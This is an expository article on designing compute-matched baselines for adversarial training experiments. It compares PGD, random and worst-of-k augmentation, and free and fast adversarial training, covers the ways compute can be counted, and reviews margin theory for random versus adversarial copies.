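# Compute-matched baselines in robustness experiments: telling the effect of an adaptive adversary from the effect of more augmentation

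## Why a robustness gain can have two causes

Machine-learning models often fail on inputs that differ only slightly from ones they handle well. An image classifier that labels a photograph correctly may mislabel it once someone tilts it by twenty degrees or changes each pixel by an amount too small to notice. Robustness is the ability to keep giving correct answers under such changes. The best-known way to increase it is adversarial training, in which a procedure called the adversary alters the training inputs to make the model do badly, and the model learns from the altered inputs. This often works, but it takes more compute than ordinary training, so a comparison between the two changes both the kind and the amount of training. A compute-matched baseline uses as much compute as the method under test but omits the ingredient in question, here the adversary, to separate the effect of the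 adversary from the effect of the extra compute.

In *Adversarial AutoAugment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on the roughly 1.2 million labelled photographs of the ImageNet training set, while a second network chose alterations that would raise the first network's error. Test error fell from 23.69 to 20.60 per cent. But the network learned from eight altered copies of every image, where ordinary training uses one, and training time rose from 160 to 1,280 processor hours. The test images were ordinary ones, so this is strictly a gain in accuracy, not robustness, but the same problem arises. We can't tell from the two error rates alone whether eight randomly altered copies would have done just as well.

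### Average loss and worst-case loss

A classifier has many adjustable numbers, called parameters and usually written $\theta$. The loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures the classifier's error on an input $x$ with correct label $y$, and is low when the classifier gives that label a high probability. Each training step runs a batch of examples through the network to compute the losses (a forward pass), works back through it to find how each parameter affects them (a backward pass), and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Training repeats this many thousands of times.

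Augmentation means training on altered copies of the data that keep the correct label, with alterations drawn at random or by a fixed rule. A cat tilted by ten degrees is still a cat. If $a$ is an alteration drawn from a distribution $P$, the objective is the average loss over alterations:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim P}\, L(\theta, a(x), y)\Big]$$

Adversarial training means training on inputs altered to raise the loss, so that the model learns to resist such alterations. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as the expected worst-case loss:

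$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted alterations, such as all changes that alter no pixel by more than a limit $\varepsilon$. Augmentation takes an average inside the brackets, while adversarial training takes a maximum.

An average is cheap to estimate, since a single random draw will do. A maximum calls for a search, and Mądry and colleagues search with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts from a random point in the permitted region, computes how the loss changes with each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls the result back if it has left the region, and repeats:

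$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ projects back into the region. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, they took seven steps of size 2 with a limit of 8, on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255. Each step needs a forward and a backward pass, so seven pairs of passes come before the one pair that updates the parameters.

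Some methods fall between random augmentation and adversarial training. One draws $k$ random copies of each example, computes the loss on each copy, and trains only on the copy with the highest loss. With $k=1$ this is ordinary random augmentation, as Yang, Wang and Heinze-Deml (2019) point out in *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness*. As $k$ grows, it approaches an exhaustive search. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, call it a "lightweight" variant of adversarial training. Random and adversarial training are therefore better thought of as two ends of a scale, which is part of why it is hard to assign credit for a gain.

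### What changes when an adversary comes in

Adding an adversary to a training run can change at least six things: how many altered examples the model learns from, how hard they are, how varied they are, whether they are updated as the model changes, how much compute the run takes, and how much effort goes into tuning. People who credit an adversary with a gain usually attribute it only to the examples being harder and being updated. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) stressed these two features in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They wrote that ordinary augmentation uses alterations expected in the test data, whereas their method used inputs that are unlikely to occur naturally but expose flaws in the model. They continually regenerated these inputs to match the current model.

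The other changes, such as more varied training images and more tuning, can also improve results on their own. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) trained CIFAR-10 classifiers on randomly rotated and shifted images. They then tested each image under 775 combinations of rotation and shift, and counted it as correct only if the classifier labelled every version correctly. Widening the random training range from 30 to 40 degrees, and from 3 to 4 pixels, raised this "grid accuracy" from 58.90 to 61.69 per cent, with no adversary or extra copies in training. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) describes a series of language-model improvements that their inventors had credited to new network designs and that later work traced to better-tuned settings. Adding an adversary also adds settings to tune.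 Gong and colleagues calculated that choosing the settings for a rival method built on PGD required training more than 150 models, compared with 20 for their own method.

Researchers have used controls since the early days of practical adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues used a one-step search, the fast gradient sign method, on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Adversarial training cut the error rate under attack from 89.4 per cent to 17.9 per cent. They then trained the same kind of network on random pixel noise of the same maximum size, and the error rate under attack was 86.2 per cent with one type of noise and 90.4 per cent with another. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) also reports that replacing adversarial images with random noise did not help. These controls do not match compute, because the one-step search needs an additional gradient calculation for every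 example. Still, it seems unlikely that twice as much noise would have closed a gap of nearly 70 points.

Pixel noise is an easy control to beat, though, because a random change to thousands of pixels almost never resembles the coordinated change an attacker would make, whereas a random rotation may well be close to the worst one. In the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues, training on random rotations and shifts, with no adversary, raised CIFAR-10 grid accuracy from 2.80 to 58.90 per cent. Conclusions drawn from a random control for one kind of alteration may therefore not carry over to another.

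### Five arms and their differences

To find how much each possible cause contributes to a gain, an experimenter can train the same network several times, adding one ingredient at a time. Each run is called an arm, as in clinical trials.

| Arm | What the model trains on | What the step from the row above measures |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The ordinary data, at the ordinary cost | – |
| Random-copies | As many random copies as the budget allows, all of them used | More copies |
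| Worst-of-k | Whichever of k random copies gives the highest loss | Selection of hard copies |
| Frozen-adversary | Examples from an adversary that stays fixed during training, as many as in the adaptive arm | A stronger search |
| Adaptive | Examples from an adversary that responds to the model's current state | Adaptation |

Some steps between arms change more than the table shows. A random-copies run learns from all $k$ copies, while a worst-of-k run learns from one and discards the rest, so moving from the first to the second adds selection but reduces the data the model learns from. It also reduces compute, since Gong and colleagues run the backward pass only on the chosen copy. Worst-of-k already uses the current model to pick its copy, so replacing it with a frozen adversary strengthens the search but removes some responsiveness to the model. A difference between neighbouring arms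 therefore estimates one ingredient's effect only if the experimenter has held the others fixed, which sometimes requires an additional arm.

Published experiments seldom include all the arms needed to separate the two causes. Engstrom and colleagues include three of them. On CIFAR-10, grid accuracy was 2.80 per cent for plain training, 58.90 for random copies and 69.17 for worst-of-10. The last ten points mix the effect of selection with the effect of extra compute, because worst-of-10 took about six times as long and the random arm used only one copy per image at each step. On ImageNet the same three arms scored 31.42, 32.90 and 52.76, which may be much stronger evidence for selection. However, random copies also lowered accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images from 75.96 to 65.96 per cent, and worst-of-10 did not. The random arm may not have finished learning a harder task, in which case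 a longer run would have helped it. A random-copies arm with six times the budget would have tested this.

The closest published method to the frozen-adversary arm is from *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017), which added adversarial examples computed on other, previously trained and fixed networks to the training data. It is not a pure frozen arm, because it also used some attacks on the current model and because several source networks give more variety than one. *A Direct Approach to Robust Deep Learning Using Adversarial Networks* (2019) compares a version of that method with an adversary that adapts throughout training. The adapting adversary generally gave the better defence against attackers with full access to the model, but neither was clearly better against attackers without access. The value of adaptation thus seems to depend on the attack in the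 final test, and an experiment with only one kind of test attack could easily miss this.

### Order and interaction

Even when an experiment includes every arm, the size of an ingredient's effect depends on which other ingredients are already present. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, for example, Yang and colleagues varied how they chose the altered copy (one at random, or the worst of ten) and whether they added a consistency penalty, a term in the loss that grows when the model's outputs on the original and the altered image disagree. Grid accuracy, averaged over five runs, was as follows.

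| | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random copy | 58.29 | 73.22 |
| Worst of 10 | 71.17 | 77.47 |

Selecting the worst copy is worth 12.88 points if it comes first and 4.25 if it comes after the penalty. The penalty is worth 14.93 points or 6.30. Added separately to the random arm, the two ingredients bring gains that sum to almost 28 points, yet together they bring 19. Much of what selection does, the penalty evidently does too. "The effect of the adversary" has no single value here, and a paper that reports only one route through the table has picked a value, perhaps without noticing. (The exact figures deserve some caution, because the researchers chose the strength of the penalty by its accuracy on the test images, which favours the right-hand column.)

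One training ingredient can also cancel the benefit of another. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reports that stronger augmentation, such as blanking out patches of the image, added essentially no benefit to adversarial training, although the same techniques help ordinary training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that some augmentations do raise robust accuracy, the share of test inputs still classified correctly under attack, in runs that also averaged the model's weights over the course of training. The value of augmentation therefore changed with a third ingredient, weight averaging.

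Surprisingly, an adversary that tracks the current model can be less useful than a frozen one if its search is weak. Tramèr and colleagues found that with a one-step search, the loss surface around each image can become so sharply curved that a single gradient step no longer points towards a damaging change. Training loss then falls because the attack has got worse, and the model stays open to attacks carried over from other networks. A frozen adversary avoids this problem because the model's training cannot affect how its examples are computed. So the adaptation step on the ladder can reduce robustness, and whether it does may depend on the strength of the search below it.

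### Two questions that need different controls

To find out whether the adversary causes the gain, an experimenter needs arms that differ only in the adversary, with the same number of copies, range of alterations, computing and tuning. Few engineers would spend money training on eight random copies of every image if something better were available, but the experiment needs that arm as a control.

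If the practical question is whether a method is the best use of a fixed budget, a deliberately wasteful control proves very little. The competing methods don't need to share any ingredients, but each should get the same budget, used as well as its designers know how, whether on longer training, a larger network, a penalty or more tuning.

An adversary can improve robustness and still not be the best choice. In the experiments of Yang and colleagues, worst-of-10 training beat random copies by 71.17 to 58.29 per cent, so selecting the worst copy probably does improve robustness, although the extra passes may explain some of the gain. But random copies with the best version of the consistency penalty reached 73.50 per cent with a fraction of the computation, which makes them the better choice for someone with a small budget.

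The practical answer also goes out of date faster. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that the one-step search, begun from a random point near the image, trains models as effectively as PGD with much less compute. They reached 45 per cent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in six minutes, where an earlier fast method had needed ten hours. That result has little bearing on whether adversaries cause robustness, but it cuts the training time by a factor of about a hundred, which changes any judgement of whether an adversary is worth the compute. Part of the saving came from standard techniques for fast training, which would also speed up a random-copies arm, so a fair practical comparison has to use the same techniques in every arm.

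## What "the same compute" can mean

Two training runs can use the same compute by one measure and very different amounts by another. A researcher building a compute-matched baseline has at least ten measures to choose from.

| Quantity | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Weight updates | Times the run changes the model's parameters |
| Passes over the data | Times the run works through the whole training set (epochs) |
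| Distinct examples | Different original images or texts, before any alteration |
| Altered copies | Changed versions that the run makes, and how many it learns from |
| Forward and backward passes | Trips through the network in either direction |
| Floating-point operations | Individual additions and multiplications |
| Wall-clock time | Hours on a stated machine |
| Model queries | Inputs on which the adversary sees the model's output |
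| Human pay | Money or hours for people who write or check examples |
| Hyperparameter trials | Runs that serve only to choose settings, such as the learning rate |

Matching two runs on one of these usually makes them differ on another. Suppose an ordinary run and a run against PGD with ten steps each make 100 passes over the training set. They make the same number of weight updates, but the PGD run needs roughly eight times as much computing. Giving the ordinary run 800 passes equalizes the computing but gives it eight times as many updates. Putting eight randomly altered copies of each image into every batch (batch augmentation) keeps the updates equal, but the model then learns from eight altered copies for every one in the PGD run. The experimenter therefore has to decide which differences could plausibly explain the result and hold those equal.

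### A worked example in cost units

A training step has three parts that take about the same amount of compute: the forward pass and two halves of the backward pass. The first half computes how the loss changes with the activations (the intermediate values in each layer) and with the input. The second half uses this to compute a gradient for every weight. Counting each part as one unit is a common approximation. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses the same proportions for a language model with $N$ parameters that reads $D$ tokens (words or pieces of words). It counts $2ND$ operations for a forward pass, another $2ND$ for a backward pass to the input that skips the weight gradients, and $6ND$ for a full training pass.

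An ordinary step therefore costs 3 units. An attack step in PGD changes the input and leaves the weights alone, so it needs no weight gradients and costs 2. Averaging the loss over $M$ random copies puts every copy through all three parts. Worst-of-$k$ training needs $k$ forward passes but only one backward pass. The costs per update are:

$$C_{\text{PGD}} = 2K+3, \qquad C_{\text{average}} = 3M, \qquad C_{\text{worst}} = k+2$$

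| Training step | Calculation | Cost | Copies learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 | 1 |
| One-step attack | 2 + 3 | 5 | 1 |
| Worst of 4 random copies | 4 + 2 | 6 | 1 |
| Average over 4 random copies | 4 × 3 | 12 | 4 |
| PGD with 10 steps | 10 × 2 + 3 | 23 | 1 |
| Worst of 21 random copies | 21 + 2 | 23 | 1 |
| Batch augmentation, M = 8 | 8 × 3 | 24 | 8 |

Batch augmentation with eight copies per image uses within 5 per cent of the compute of ten-step PGD, so it is a natural choice for the random-copies arm. Training on the worst of 21 copies matches PGD's compute exactly and, like PGD, trains the model on only one copy per image.

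Gong and colleagues describe the extra compute for their worst-of-$k$ method as slight, but in these units, a step with the four copies they use on ImageNet takes twice the compute of an ordinary step. This is still half the compute needed to average over the same four copies. The estimate can also be too low. Worst-of-10 training should take four times as long as ordinary training, but it took about six times as long in the experiments of Engstrom and colleagues.

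### Why ten-step PGD often counts as eleven

In these units, ten-step PGD takes 7.7 times as much compute as ordinary training, but many researchers would put the figure at 11. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) reasoned in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that each attack step needs a complete forward and backward pass, which takes about as much compute as the pair of passes that updates the weights. $K$ attack steps then multiply the compute by roughly $K+1$. *RanAT4BIE* (2025), on extracting information from biomedical texts, counts every backward pass as two forward passes, which leads to the same multiple. With a multiple of 11, the baseline needs eleven random copies per image instead of eight.

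The units above put each attack step at 0.67 of an ordinary training update, and published timings fall on both sides of that ratio. On CIFAR-100, a hundred-class relative of CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues needed 811 minutes for ordinary training, 2,053 with two attack steps and 5,157 with seven, so each step added about 0.77 of the ordinary time. In the CIFAR-10 runs of Wong and Rice, an epoch with one forward and one backward pass per update took 13.1 seconds, and each attack step added about 13.3, a ratio of about 1. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) has timings for handwritten digits that imply a ratio of only about a half. At these three ratios, ten attack steps would multiply training time by about 9, 11 and 6 respectively.

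Software probably accounts for part of the spread. A program that computes weight gradients during the attack and then discards them uses 3 units per attack step, which gives a multiple of exactly 11. The multiple also depends on which weights the run trains. Developers often adapt a language model by freezing its original weights and training a small set of added ones, called an adapter. He and colleagues estimate about $4ND$ for such an update, because the weight gradients take almost no compute. An ordinary step then takes 2 units and ten-step PGD takes 22, so the multiple is again 11 and eight copies are too few. It seems safest to time one attack step in the code being used and set the number of copies from that.

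### Operations and hours

A baseline with the same number of operations may still take a different amount of time. Eight random copies can go through the network in parallel if the machine has enough memory, whereas the ten steps of PGD have to run one after another. Overheads also affect the time. He et al. designed a form of adversarial training for language models that uses less compute. On a model with 1.4 billion parameters, it cut both the estimated operations and the measured time by about 32 per cent. On a model with 3 billion parameters, it cut the operations by 41 per cent but the time by only 12.7 per cent. They attribute the gap to overheads such as synchronisation and moving data in memory.

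*Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection* (2025) tests a method that attacks only some of the images in each batch. The paper describes the saving on CIFAR-10 as nearly twofold, but the times it reports fall from 255.62 minutes to 198.53, a factor of 1.29. Attack steps take up only part of a run, so cutting them by some fraction cuts the total time by a smaller fraction.

Relative overheads need the same care because they depend on what the method is added to. *TASER* (2026) proposes a loss term that makes the model's output smoother. The term multiplies training time by 2.45 for an ordinary run but by only 1.17 to 1.27 for an adversarial one. It may well add about the same number of seconds in both cases, which would be a smaller share of the adversarial run because the attack already makes that run longer.

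Some researchers measure compute by counting forward and backward passes, which avoids differences in hardware. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) reports about two of each per weight update for its own method, and about 5.5 times as many passes for two adversarial alternatives. Counts per update are easy to compare across laboratories, but they leave out how many updates each method needs. A dispute over fast adversarial training centred on this omission.

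### Free and fast adversarial training

By 2019, the compute needed for PGD training had become a serious obstacle. Training a CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD took about four days on one graphics processor, and for ImageNet some groups had used 53 or 128 processors at once. Shafahi and colleagues noticed that a single backward pass can produce gradients for both the weights and the input. Their "free" method uses the weight gradient to update the model and the input gradient to update the perturbation (the change added to the image). The method repeats each batch $m$ times so that the perturbation can build up, and divides the number of epochs by $m$ to keep the number of updates the same.

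On CIFAR-10 with $m=8$, free training took 785 minutes and ordinary training 780. Robust accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack was 46.82 per cent for free training and 0.00 for ordinary training. Seven-step PGD training reached 45.84 per cent in 5,418 minutes. Free and ordinary training used the same number of updates and almost the same time, so extra computing cannot explain the 47-point gain. The experiment had no random-noise arm, but noise had done so little against pixel attacks in earlier experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues that including one would probably not have changed this conclusion. Free training also lowered accuracy on unaltered images, from 95.01 to 85.96 per cent.

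Wong and Rice then argued that free training still took a lot of compute. They gave three methods the same efficient learning-rate schedule and low-precision arithmetic, and measured how long each took to reach 45 per cent robust accuracy.

| Method | Epochs | Seconds per epoch | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with 7 steps | 10 | 104.94 | 17.49 |
| Free, m = 8 | 80 | 13.08 | 17.44 |
| One step from a random start | 15 | 25.36 | 6.34 |

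An epoch of free training took an eighth as much compute as an epoch of PGD, but free training needed eight times as many epochs, so it saved no compute. Its 80 epochs count every repeat of a batch, so both runs visited each image ten times and made eight pairs of passes per visit. Free training updated the weights eight times per visit, while PGD updated them once. The one-step attack used twice as much compute per epoch as free training but needed far fewer epochs.

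With the same schedule and arithmetic for both, the hundredfold saving over free training shrinks to less than threefold.

The better choice of method also depends on the target accuracy, which a single time-to-threshold figure doesn't show. In longer runs, the one-step method reached 46.06 per cent in 12 minutes and seven-step PGD reached 50.69 per cent in 69 minutes. The one-step method is therefore the better choice for a target of 45 per cent, but reaching 50 per cent requires the longer PGD training.

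The lower-compute methods also failed when the attacker could change pixels by more. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) found in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that one-step training from a random start worked up to a limit of 9 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, but gave zero robust accuracy at 10. Free training also collapsed at larger limits. In this failure, known as catastrophic overfitting, the model learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its resistance to stronger ones. In one run without a random start, accuracy under the one-step attack jumped from 43.5 to 86.7 per cent while accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1 to 0. Stopping before the collapse recovers some robustness, but at a limit of 16 the one-step method still reached only 22.24 per cent, against 30.65 for ten-step PGD, so equal robustness at a limit of 8 did not carry over to 16.

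Andriushchenko and Flammarion prevented the collapse with a penalty that keeps the gradient similar across nearby inputs. However, as Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, the penalty makes one-step training three to four times slower, which loses much of the time saved over ten-step PGD. They found that adding random noise to the image before the one-step attack worked about as well, with 29.40 per cent robust accuracy at a limit of 16 and almost no extra compute. Three other common augmentations, tested in the same way, left robust accuracy at zero, so the benefit does not seem to come from more varied data. The researchers' explanation is that noise makes the loss closer to a straight line around each image, which keeps the one-step attack accurate.

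Researchers are still developing fast methods, and some still use free training. *Defense That Attacks*, a 2025 paper on how attacks transfer between models, uses it for all its adversarially trained networks.

### A published table of costs per step

*Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) reports compute in unusual detail. Its method, AdversarialAugment (AdA), passes each image through an auxiliary network that returns a slightly changed image. The adversary adjusts that network's weights by gradient steps until the changed image raises the classifier's loss. A table compares the compute used by AdA and seven related methods. In the table, $M$ is the number of attack steps, $S$ is the number of times one method repeats its whole attack with a different setting, and $W$ is the number of changes to the classifier's own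 weights, usually one. $O(M)$ means that compute grows in proportion to $M$.

| Method | Passes through the classifier | Passes through an auxiliary network |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix (random mixtures of image operations) | O(1) | None |
| DeepAugment (random distortions of an auxiliary network) | O(1) | O(1) |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation (attacks the weights only) | O(W) | None |
| PGD adversarial training, and its variant TRADES | O(M) | None |
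| Adversarial weight perturbation (attacks images and weights) | O(M + W) | None |
| AdA | O(M) | O(M) |
| Perceptual adversarial training | O(M · S) | O(M · S) |

This notation shows how compute grows but omits the constants needed to match a baseline. On CIFAR-10, AdA takes ten attack steps, so the classifier's share is 23 units per update. Each attack step also needs a forward pass, a backward pass and weight gradients in the auxiliary network, and one last forward pass makes the final image. Together these add 31 units for the auxiliary network, whose units are smaller than the classifier's. An AugMix update takes about 3 units plus some image operations that need little compute. Calian and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 classifiers for 300 epochs with the same schedule, so they matched updates and passes over the data, but AdA used more than seven times as much compute as AugMix.

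Because the adversary needs so much compute, the researchers also scaled down the ImageNet experiment, cutting the attack from ten steps to three and shrinking the training images from 224 to 128 pixels across. They trained the baselines on the small images too. This matches the inputs fairly, but AugMix could have trained on full-size images with a fraction of AdA's compute.

Counting images can also mislead within a single run. *Fast AdvProp* (2022) trains on a mixture of clean and attacked images and reuses attack gradients to update the model. An attacked image then gets two forward and backward passes, while a clean image gets one, so attacked images get a larger share of the training even when there are equal numbers of each. The method rebalances the mixture for this reason.

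### Costs outside the training step

Much of the compute is used before the main training run or alongside it. Calian and colleagues trained two of their four auxiliary networks for 90 epochs and downloaded the other two. Training a downloaded network also took compute, which matters for a comparison, and its training images may add to the distinct examples that influence the final classifier. DeepAugment can produce its images in advance, but the compute for this still counts toward the total. Methods that search for a good augmentation policy may train many models before the main run, and an adversary that is itself a network, as in *Adversarial AutoAugment*, needs its own updates.

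With language models, searching for attacks can take far more computation than training. R2D2, for example, trains a model on a pool of attack texts found by a long search over possible wordings. For a model with 8 billion parameters, He and colleagues estimated that R2D2 takes a total of 3,750 trillion operations per 512 tokens of training data. A full training pass over those tokens takes about 25 trillion, so a baseline matched to R2D2 on weight updates alone would get less than 1 per cent of its computation.

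The budget should include failed attacks and the judging of attacks, because the experimenter could have spent the same money on more ordinary examples. An adversary that writes prompts may try many that have no effect, and a second model often has to judge each one. People who write attacks usually expect to be paid for the failures too.

The compute used for tuning is perhaps the easiest to overlook, since a paper may describe only the final run. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained a one-step method with no random start at a limit of 8 and stopped each run before any collapse. Reducing the step size from 8 to 7 raised robust accuracy from 36.35 to 45.35 per cent, with no extra compute per run. The random start that Wong and Rice had recommended gave 45.60 per cent, so it appears to add 9.25 points over the untuned baseline but only 0.25 over the tuned one.

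Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *SORA* that many fast methods depend on a large amount of hidden tuning of this kind. They used one set of settings for their own method across six datasets, and gave each rival the best single configuration from earlier work. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, their method reached 35.54 per cent robust accuracy and a rival that relies on added noise reached 1.90 per cent. They also searched for better settings for the rivals, but found none that did well on PathMNIST without doing markedly worse on other datasets. The trials used to choose SORA's own settings should also be counted in its compute, but a method that needs tuning once uses less compute than one that needs it for every dataset.

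### Which quantity to match

The right compute match depends on the claim, and showing that an adaptive adversary causes an improvement often takes two baselines. For ten-step PGD, one baseline trains on the worst of 21 random copies, which matches both PGD's compute and the number of copies used for training. The other is batch augmentation with eight copies, which matches the compute but uses all of it for training. If PGD beats both, extra compute is an unlikely explanation.

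| Claim | What to match |
|---|---|
| The adversary's examples teach the model more than random ones do | Weight updates, passes over the data, altered copies learned from, hyperparameter trials |
| The gain does not come from extra computing | Forward and backward passes or floating-point operations, including those that make the examples |
| The gain does not come from extra data | Distinct examples, including those used to pretrain any auxiliary network |
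| An adaptive adversary beats a frozen one | Altered copies learned from, and model queries, including failed attempts |
| People write more useful attacks than a program does | Number of examples kept, with human pay and computing converted to one total cost |
| The method reaches a given robustness soonest | Wall-clock time on the same machine, with the same arithmetic and an efficient schedule for each method |
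| The method carries over easily to new data | Hyperparameter trials per dataset |
| The method is the best use of a fixed budget | Total cost, including pretraining, search, judging and tuning |

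## What theory predicts about random and worst-case copies

Ten-step PGD takes about as much compute per update as training on eight random copies of each image, or on the worst of 21 such copies. For simple models, theory gives some idea of how close either baseline could come to PGD. This depends mostly on the number of independent ways to alter an input, which is 3,072 for the pixel values of a 32 × 32 colour image and three for a rotation combined with a shift.

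### Margin and the number of copies

The margin of a classifier is the distance from its decision boundary, where its answer changes, to the nearest training point. An attacker who can move inputs by less than the margin cannot change the answer on any training example. A linear classifier in $d$ dimensions computes the sign of $w\cdot x+b$, so its boundary is a flat plane and its margin is

$$\gamma=\min_{x}\frac{|w\cdot x+b|}{\lVert w\rVert}.$$

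Rajput, Feng and colleagues (2019) asked how large a margin augmentation alone can guarantee in *Does Data Augmentation Lead to Positive Margin?*. They assume that a plane can separate the two classes, with a best possible margin of $\gamma^*$, and that training may return any plane that classifies all the originals and copies correctly, regardless of its margin. The guaranteed margin is that of the worst such plane. Without copies it is zero, because a separating plane can touch a training point.

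In $d$ dimensions, guaranteeing a positive margin takes at least $d+1$ added points. With fewer, some separating plane can always be tilted or shifted until it touches a training point without crossing any added one. If well placed, $d+1$ points are enough to guarantee the full $\gamma^*$. The construction puts $d$ points of one class on the best plane and one point of the other class in the middle of them, so that no other plane separates everything. Placing these points requires already knowing the best plane, so the result shows what ideal points could do, not what an actual adversary finds. Methods that only make small changes to existing examples need more points, and for some datasets they need at least one copy of every training example.

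Random copies do much worse. Suppose each copy is a training point plus a step of length $r$ in a random direction. With $N$ copies in total, the guaranteed margin is, with probability at least $1-\delta$, no larger than

$$r\,\sqrt{\frac{2\ln (N/\delta)}{d}}.$$

The proof slides the best plane, without turning it, towards one class until it is a small distance $\varepsilon$ from the nearest example. This plane still separates the original data. A copy can rule it out only by landing on the wrong side, which requires a random step of more than $\varepsilon$ in the direction perpendicular to the plane. In high dimensions a random step's length is spread over all the directions, so this happens with probability at most $e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2r^2}$. Multiplying by $N$ bounds the chance that any copy lands on the wrong side, and setting this bound equal to $\delta$ gives the formula.

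For $d=3{,}072$, there is a 99 per cent probability that a million copies guarantee at most 11 per cent of $r$. A 50 per cent chance of guaranteeing half of $r$ would require more than $10^{166}$ copies.

The exponential count applies when the noise is about as long as the margin one wants. Rajput and colleagues also prove that longer noise can require far fewer copies. If $r$ is around $\sqrt{d/\ln N}$ times $\gamma^*$, about $d^2$ copies of each example guarantee a constant fraction of $\gamma^*$. In 3,072 dimensions, that is 9.4 million copies per example, with noise nearly ten times as long as the best margin, to guarantee roughly 18 per cent of that margin. This is far less than $10^{166}$ but still well beyond any training budget. Making the noise much longer doesn't help, because the copies of one class start to surround examples of the other and no plane can separate them.

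Similar results hold for some nonlinear classifiers. Rajput and colleagues call a classifier "respectful" if, when nearby training points share a label, it gives that label to every point between them. Nearest-neighbour classifiers are respectful at small enough distances. For some datasets, guaranteeing a positive margin then requires about $d+1$ copies of every training example, and the margin from random copies again grows only with the square root of a logarithm. Whether deep networks are respectful is an empirical question, but Rajput and colleagues cite evidence that networks often assign the same label along a straight line between two images of the same class.

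### What an adaptive adversary adds

Rajput and colleagues left adaptive adversaries as an open problem. Three of them and a new co-author studied it in *Convergence and Margin of Adversarial Training on Separable Data* (Charles, Wright and colleagues, 2019). Their adversary moves each training point by the step of length at most $\alpha$ that is most damaging for the current plane, and adds the resulting points to the data.

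Adding worst-case copies made against the latest plane can fail as badly as adding random noise. If the training procedure may return any plane that fits all the points so far, it can return small-margin planes for a number of rounds exponential in $d$, even with only two training examples. Each round rules out the latest plane and others close to it, but a high-dimensional space has room for exponentially many planes that are not close to one another. Hard, up-to-date examples therefore do not guarantee a large margin by themselves.

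The picture changes when the model learns by small gradient steps. The simplest case is the Perceptron, an old algorithm that corrects its weights whenever it misclassifies an example. Charles and colleagues give it adversarial examples in place of ordinary ones, with planes through the origin and inputs of length at most 1. Let $w^*$ be the direction of length 1 that achieves the best margin $\gamma^*$. Each correction raises $w\cdot w^*$ by at least $\gamma^*-\alpha$ and the squared length of $w$ by at most $(1+\alpha)^2$. After $T$ corrections, then,

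$$T(\gamma^*-\alpha)\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\;\le\;\sqrt{T}\,(1+\alpha), \qquad\text{so}\qquad T\le\Big(\frac{1+\alpha}{\gamma^*-\alpha}\Big)^2.$$

When the corrections stop, the margin is at least $\alpha$. With $\gamma^*=0.5$ and $\alpha=0.25$, reaching that margin takes at most 25 corrections, and the bound does not depend on $d$. The researchers prove a similar polynomial bound for logistic regression, a linear classifier that outputs probabilities.

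Gradient descent on ordinary data also approaches the largest margin, but slowly. In one example, the weight in the useful direction grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so recovering from a bad starting direction can take exponentially many steps. In experiments on artificial data and on measurements of iris flowers, adversarial training reached a given margin much sooner.

These results compare an adaptive arm with a plain arm and include no random-copies arm. Gradient descent on random copies would presumably also tend towards large margins, but the bounds of Rajput and colleagues cover any training procedure, including one that picks the worst plane available. The bounds are therefore probably too pessimistic for a random-copies arm trained in the usual way, though neither paper shows by how much.

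### Average of k copies, worst of k copies

A different calculation, by Gong and colleagues, avoids this problem by looking at the training objective itself. It compares the average loss over $k$ random copies with the loss on the worst of them, which is what their method, MaxUp, trains on. Let each copy be $x+z_i$, where every entry of $z_i$ is independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. For small noise,

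$$L(x+z_i)=L(x)+g\cdot z_i+O(\sigma^2).$$

The noise is as likely to point along the gradient as against it, so $g\cdot z_i$ is zero on average. Averaging over the copies therefore removes the first-order term:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^k L(x+z_i)\Big]=L(x)+O(\sigma^2).$$

For the worst copy, divide $g\cdot z_i$ by the length of the gradient, $\lVert g\rVert$. The result is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, whatever the dimension. The largest of $k$ such numbers is positive on average for $k>1$, and grows like $\sigma\sqrt{\ln k}$. Hence

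$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k} L(x+z_i)\Big]=L(x)+c_k\lVert g\rVert+O(\sigma^2),$$

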